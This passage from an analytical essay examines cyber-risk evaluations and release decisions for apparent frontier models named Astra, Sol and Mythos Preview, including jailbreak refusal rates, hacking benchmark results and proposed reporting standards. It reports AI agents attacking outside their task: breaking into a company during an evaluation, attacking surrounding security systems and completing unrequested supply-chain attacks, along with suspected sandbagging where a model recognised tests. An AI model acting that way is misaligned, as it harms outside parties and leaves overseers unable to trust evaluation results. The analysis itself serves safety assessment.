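The release decision therefore depended heavily on how well the safeguards worked. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI might block the attacker's account before the tenth. But an attacker can also look for a better trick. In February 2026 AISI had announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests) even in the best-defended systems.

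Outsiders had little time to examine the case for release. OpenAI published its Critical finding two days before launch and left further details of its tests to the system card, the document on testing and safeguards that it publishes with a new model.

### Irregular's assessment

Irregular tested Astra and Sol on its real-software suite FrontierCyber, on the longer scenarios of CyScenarioBench, and on 22 short challenges. Irregular reports these results:

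| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Short challenges: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

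Both models attempted the same version of FrontierCyber, and the increase from 34 to 86 solved challenges is far too large to be due to chance. Astra also succeeded at least once in nine of the ten long scenarios. It found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

Irregular labels challenges by how difficult it predicts they will be, but the results suggest that it does not predict well which ones models will find difficult. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A success on a Hard challenge may therefore be less impressive than the label implies.

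Astra was no better than Sol at evading detection. A good security team might therefore give a company some protection by noticing an intruder, even if Astra can find flaws in the company's software.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets".

### What counts as hardened

"Hardened" meant something different in the Zero Energy test, where Astra later broke into a hardened network in every completed run, so that result doesn't necessarily contradict this conclusion.

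AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a reviewed security design, where most of the reported hardening was in how the network was arranged. An intruder might get through by combining weaknesses in several systems. FrontierCyber challenges, by contrast, usually require a model to defeat a particular product that specialists may already have spent years checking for flaws. A model could do well at one of these tasks and fail at the other.

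Zero Energy was also not fully hardened in Irregular's sense, given its disabled Windows protections, missing updates and router error.

Differences in token budget could also have affected the results. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. Irregular does not report a token budget or scaffold in its assessment, so readers cannot tell whether Astra failed the Elite challenges because they were too hard or because it ran out of tokens.

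Irregular's conclusion is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, because both concern real software. OpenAI reported that Astra had escaped a hardened browser's sandbox. Irregular had turned the sandbox off in the browser challenge it described, and noted that a complete attack would also have to escape it. The results may differ because OpenAI's experts helped the model more, allowed it more tokens or chose an easier browser. Irregular could test these explanations by running Astra on OpenAI's browser target without expert help, and by repeating the Elite challenges with a much higher token limit.

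Zero Energy is relevant to the other condition for Critical, which concerns new attack strategies carried out from start to finish. CursDeGuvernare reports that the agents' independent research there supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. AISI published the result three months after OpenAI made its decision. If OpenAI had waited for such a test, it might have kept Astra at High and released it with weaker safeguards in the meantime. OpenAI therefore made the better choice by acting when it could not rule out Critical, even though the evidence in August was incomplete.

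### Attacks nobody requested

OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra might attack someone without being told to. It based one test on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company while taking a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. The model received some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another test, an automated reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

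However, AISI reported a few weeks later, on 28 September, that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

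The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if AISI gave both models the same number of runs. The smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If the models were equally likely to complete an attack, Sol would fall this far behind Astra less than 1% of the time, even with so few runs.

The two organisations may have measured different things. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect explicit restrictions and then tested it in a situation modelled on a known incident. Astra could have learned to behave well there without learning to leave outsiders alone in general. The rate of completed attacks also depends on a model's skill as well as its inclination to attack. If both models begin an unrequested attack in 30% of runs, but Sol completes a fifth of its attacks and Astra nearly all of them, their rates will be 6% and almost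 30%.

If Astra is better at finishing what it starts, the higher rate does not mean its training made its behaviour worse, but Astra is still more dangerous to the people it attacks. OpenAI was therefore right to add monitoring as a second layer of protection rather than rely on its own tests of Astra's behaviour. AISI's rates do not show how often customers would encounter such attacks, because AISI ran the tests in simulation and without the classifiers.

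### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar decision with Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026, as AISI noted, and restricted access to it. OpenAI later released Astra widely but restricted its most dangerous abilities.

AISI published its evaluation after the announcement. The model's three completed runs of The Last Ones showed that it could attack a weakly defended network, but did not show whether it could attack a well-defended one. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run and reported that the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that AISI had explicitly directed the model to carry out the attacks. The results are therefore not evidence that it would attack anyone unprompted.

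AISI's public evidence about Mythos Preview was thus weaker than OpenAI's later evidence about Astra, yet Anthropic imposed the stricter limit on access. This was defensible because the ranges had measured only a lower bound on the model's hacking ability, and a developer can widen access later much more easily than it can undo an attack.

If a developer restricts access to the whole model, people without access cannot misuse it by getting past its refusals, but they also cannot use it for defence. A small hospital that cannot afford a security team may need such a model more than a bank does, and is less likely to be on a developer's list. OpenAI's approach reaches more of these defenders, at the risk that attackers will defeat the safeguards. Which approach is better depends on how well the safeguards work and how carefully the developer vets its customers, as well as on the model's hacking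 scores.

### Four days before launch

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI. The launch date of 17 November is better documented, appearing in both Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). OpenAI therefore had four days between the end of government testing and the launch, two of them a weekend.

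The test dates are plausible, but twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours fit into four days only if AISI ran several at once. OpenAI also confirmed that AISI tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said it launched the model with stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for broader access.

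OpenAI appears to have had at least some of AISI's findings by launch. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model's system card covers hacking evaluations by AISI and Irregular, and that AISI placed the model at the frontier. OpenAI may not have had the Zero Energy result by then.

Even if it did, the result could not have raised the model's rating, because OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level in its framework. thezvi suggests that the framework might need a higher one. Without it, OpenAI has no preset rule for what to do when a Critical model becomes much more capable. It can still strengthen the safeguards, as it did for GPT-6.2. Its tests had shown that the new models were easier to trick into giving forbidden help, so it adjusted which requests they would refuse. It also planned to offer a version with fewer hacking refusals only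 to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red.

The outside results again seemed to disagree. According to thezvi, Irregular found no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas on Zero Energy the newer model needed well under half the time and money. Both findings may be correct, because a model can become more efficient without solving more challenges. But OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests, and thezvi suspects that the model underperformed in some evaluations, mainly on biology. Irregular should therefore check the transcripts before concluding from the unchanged scores that the model's ability has not grown.

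The public learned of the Zero Energy result on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. The British prime minister had seen it before he spoke about AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber. AISI had reasons to wait, since it checks transcripts by hand and the NCSC published advice alongside the results. But two weeks is roughly a tenth of the time AISI expects open-weight models to take to catch up. AISI could have briefly announced on launch day that a model had solved its hardest range with safeguards off, and published the details later.

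### What a usable report states

A safety committee deciding on a release, or a company deciding how quickly to patch its systems, needs to know how testers obtained a score. A usable report states:

- The exact version of the model and the dates of the tests. It should also identify the version of each test, because developers revise those too. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added results from the new versions.
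- Which safeguards were active.
- The scaffold, including the agent's tools, how it handled earlier history, and whether it had internet access.
- The budget in both tokens and money, with an explanation of how the testers counted. At the price of $8 per million input tokens that Rojas gives for GPT-6.2 Astra, 73.1 million tokens would cost at least $585. AISI's median run cost $168, probably because OpenAI charges less for text the model has already processed.
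- The number of runs, including any that ended early, such as GPT-6 Astra's twelfth on Zero Energy.
- How long a skilled person would need, and whether anyone timed a person doing the task.
- Faults in the test and whether they made it easier, as the router error did in Zero Energy, or harder.
- Whether scores were still rising at the limit, as they were for Mythos Preview.
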